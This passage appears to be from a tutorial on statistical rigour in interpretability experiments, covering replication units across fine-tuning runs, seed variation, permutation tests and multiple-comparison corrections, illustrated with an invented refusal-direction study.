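We conclude that, when we fine-tune this model with this recipe, the step-100 direction still lowers refusal at step 400. It lowers refusal about three quarters as much as the step-400 direction does, and more than any of 99 matched controls. However, the two directions are no more similar than arbitrary contrasts between the same prompts can be.

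### The unit of replication

The verdict is about a training recipe, so another test of it requires another training run. The team therefore has only five replicates, one per run, even though it has 2,000 answers for each intervention.

If the team treated all the answers as independent, the 18-point drop would have a standard error of about 1.5 points and a 95% interval of 15 to 21 points. The variation between the five runs gives a standard error of 2.5 points and, with the larger multiplier that five values require, an interval of 11 to 25 points. More prompts would make each run's measurement more precise, but no number of prompts, layers or checkpoints from the same five runs can show how much a sixth run would differ.

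All five runs show a drop. If drops and rises were equally likely, all five runs would agree in sign with probability $2\times(1/2)^5 = 0.0625$, so a two-sided sign test on five runs can't reach 0.05. With six runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031. The 11-to-25 interval excludes zero only under the assumption that runs vary roughly normally, which five values can't confirm.

This doesn't conflict with the p-value of 0.01, which comes from comparing the tested direction with other directions in the same five models. The p-value is evidence that the direction matters in those models, and the agreement between runs is evidence that the result would recur.

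Jeon and colleagues also had five seeds and noted that a rank test can't reach significance with so few. They instead used a descriptive rule, calling a gain clear if it exceeded twice its standard deviation over seeds. Only 5 of their 30 gains from pretraining met this rule. The invented effect of 18 also meets it, since its standard deviation is 5.6.

Choosing the wrong unit of analysis can change a test's conclusion. Robbani replaced activations for one demographic group with those for another and measured the effect on the model's predicted survey answers. Each test had 240 items, 20 questions for each of 12 pairs of groups. For groups defined by race and political ideology, the p-value after correcting for the search over layers was 0.0005 when the unit was the item and 0.066 when it was the pair.

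Yang and Song fixed the layer, direction, size and outcome of an intervention on GPT-OSS before testing it on 30 new prompts. Attention sinks became stronger on every prompt. A sign test over prompts would give a p-value of about two in a billion, but their comparison with 64 random directions of the same size gave 0.046. Random directions can also have consistent effects across prompts, so agreement between prompts is weak evidence that the chosen direction differs from a random one.

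Checkpoints can inflate the number of observations in the same way. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each model once on harmless data and once on harmful data, then made five more checkpoints by averaging the two sets of weights in different proportions. They counted each pairing of a checkpoint with a social group as one observation, so seven checkpoints and nine groups gave 63 observations per model from only two training runs. The correlations describe those checkpoints, but the p-values are too small if taken as evidence about new fine-tunes.

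### What a new seed can reveal

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) shows the risk of relying on one seed. Averaged over three new seeds at each training set size, the error score of a LoRA adapter was flat, between 0.0397 and 0.0407. With seed 42 alone, it had fallen from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew, suggesting steady improvement. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeating one LoRA recipe with new seeds produced roughly twice the variation indicated by the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of test questions.

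A seed can control different parts of an experiment. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses seeds to vary the data split in its classification experiments, and uses a single seed with a large test set in its causal experiments. The models stay the same, so varying the seed tests only the analysis. In the invented test, each seed changes the adapter's initial weights and the order of the training data, but all five runs start from the same pretrained model.

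Starting every run from the same pretrained model may make the runs more alike. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that when training started from random weights, changing a single weight early on could send otherwise identical runs to different solutions. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, though this varied greatly between tasks. However, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found that representations from different pretraining seeds diverged early and stayed different. The verdict in this invented example therefore applies to only one pretrained model, however many times the team fine-tunes it.

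### Permuting runs instead of pairs

The team can also use the five runs to check whether each run keeps its own direction or all the runs share roughly the same one. It compares every step-100 direction with every step-400 direction, which gives 25 cosines. The five that compare a run with itself average 0.62, and the 20 that compare different runs average 0.59.

The 25 cosines are not independent because they come from only ten directions. If run C has an unusual direction at step 400, it affects five of them. The team therefore keeps the step-100 directions in place and reassigns the step-400 directions among the runs, moving each direction's five cosines together. There are $5! = 120$ ways to do this. If four of them, including the true assignment, give a same-run average of at least 0.62, the p-value is $4/120 = 0.033$.

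Shuffling the 25 cosines individually would give 53,130 ways to choose five of them, so the p-value could appear as low as 0.00002. The correct test still shows some run-specific persistence, but the difference of 0.03 is small. Most of the similarity apparently comes from what the runs share, such as the base model, the training data and the prompts.

Control fine-tunes can also help with the limits of having only five seeds. Suppose the team trains five more models on unrelated data and compares the two groups. Ten runs can be divided into two labelled groups of five in 252 ways, so a two-sided permutation test can give a p-value as low as $2/252\approx 0.008$.

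### Many layers and checkpoints

The team may later want to explore the other layers and the checkpoints it saved at steps 200 and 300. Four checkpoints make six pairs, and comparing each pair at all 32 layers makes 192 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would require $p\le 0.05/192\approx 0.00026$ for each comparison, which takes at least 3,839 shuffles.

A max-statistic test needs far fewer shuffles. For each shuffle, the team computes all the comparisons and keeps the largest value. It then compares the largest real value with the distribution of these maxima. Suppose the best layer has a cosine of 0.70 between steps 100 and 400, and the 95th percentile of the maxima over layers is 0.73. The cosine exceeds the 0.66 threshold for a single layer but isn't significant once the test accounts for the search over layers. When the search includes several pairs of checkpoints, the team first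 has to put their cosines on a common scale, because neighbouring checkpoints are naturally more similar.

The same shuffle must apply at every layer and checkpoint to preserve the correlations between layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shares shuffles across layers in this way when comparing the layers of two models. In Aamir and Bin Adil's smallest model, the best of 336 attention heads had an AUROC of 0.742, above their usual threshold of 0.70. But the 95th percentile of the maxima from the shuffles was also 0.742, so a search through noise could have produced a result as good.

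Aamir and Bin Adil also found that a threshold of the mean plus two standard deviations can fail when shuffled values have heavy tails. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best head's AUROC of 0.840 exceeded the corrected threshold of 0.821 but not the head's own threshold of 0.924. Because they had pre-registered both thresholds, they kept the failed test as their main result and reported the corrected test alongside it.

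Correlation also makes it harder to identify the first checkpoint at which a direction is stable. Researchers often require several consecutive values above a threshold, but neighbouring values tend to cross it together. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this for layers, using simulated data in which a weak signal began at stage 20. Requiring three consecutive values placed the start at stage 1, while requiring five placed it correctly at stage 20. On a real protein-structure model with shuffled labels, the three-value rule wrongly found a signal in 12% to 17% of cases and the five-value rule in 4% to 7%. The number of values needed for checkpoints depends on how often the team saves them, because that affects how strongly they are correlated. The team can calibrate its rule by repeatedly shuffling the labels, applying the same shuffled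 labels to every checkpoint in the series each time, and counting how often the rule finds a stable direction.

The main test needs no correction for testing multiple layers because the team fixed one layer in advance. *Excess Separability* (2026) applies the same principle to its single pre-registered statistic. For tests across several models or benchmarks, it recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. If the invented team had planned to count either of its two claims passing as success, it would have had to split the 5% error rate between them, and the ablation result would still have passed at 2.5%.

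### What to report

| What to state | What remains open without it |
|---|---|
| The claim, layer, measure and threshold, and when the team fixed them | Whether the result is the best of many attempts |
| The number of training runs, and what each seed changes | Whether a new run would give the same result |
| The extraction recipe, and whether both checkpoints used the same prompts | Whether shared errors raised the cosine |
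| The reliability at each checkpoint | Whether a low cosine reflects movement or noise |
| The full range of shuffled-label and unrelated-concept values | Whether the similarity is specific to the concept |
| The effects of the old direction, the new direction and every control | How much of the effect transferred, and whether other ablations would do the same |
| The behaviour without intervention, and the share of incoherent answers | Whether the intervention simply damaged the model |
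| The number of comparisons, and the correction | Whether the search alone could have produced the result |
| Failed tests and departures from the plan | Which results the team left out |
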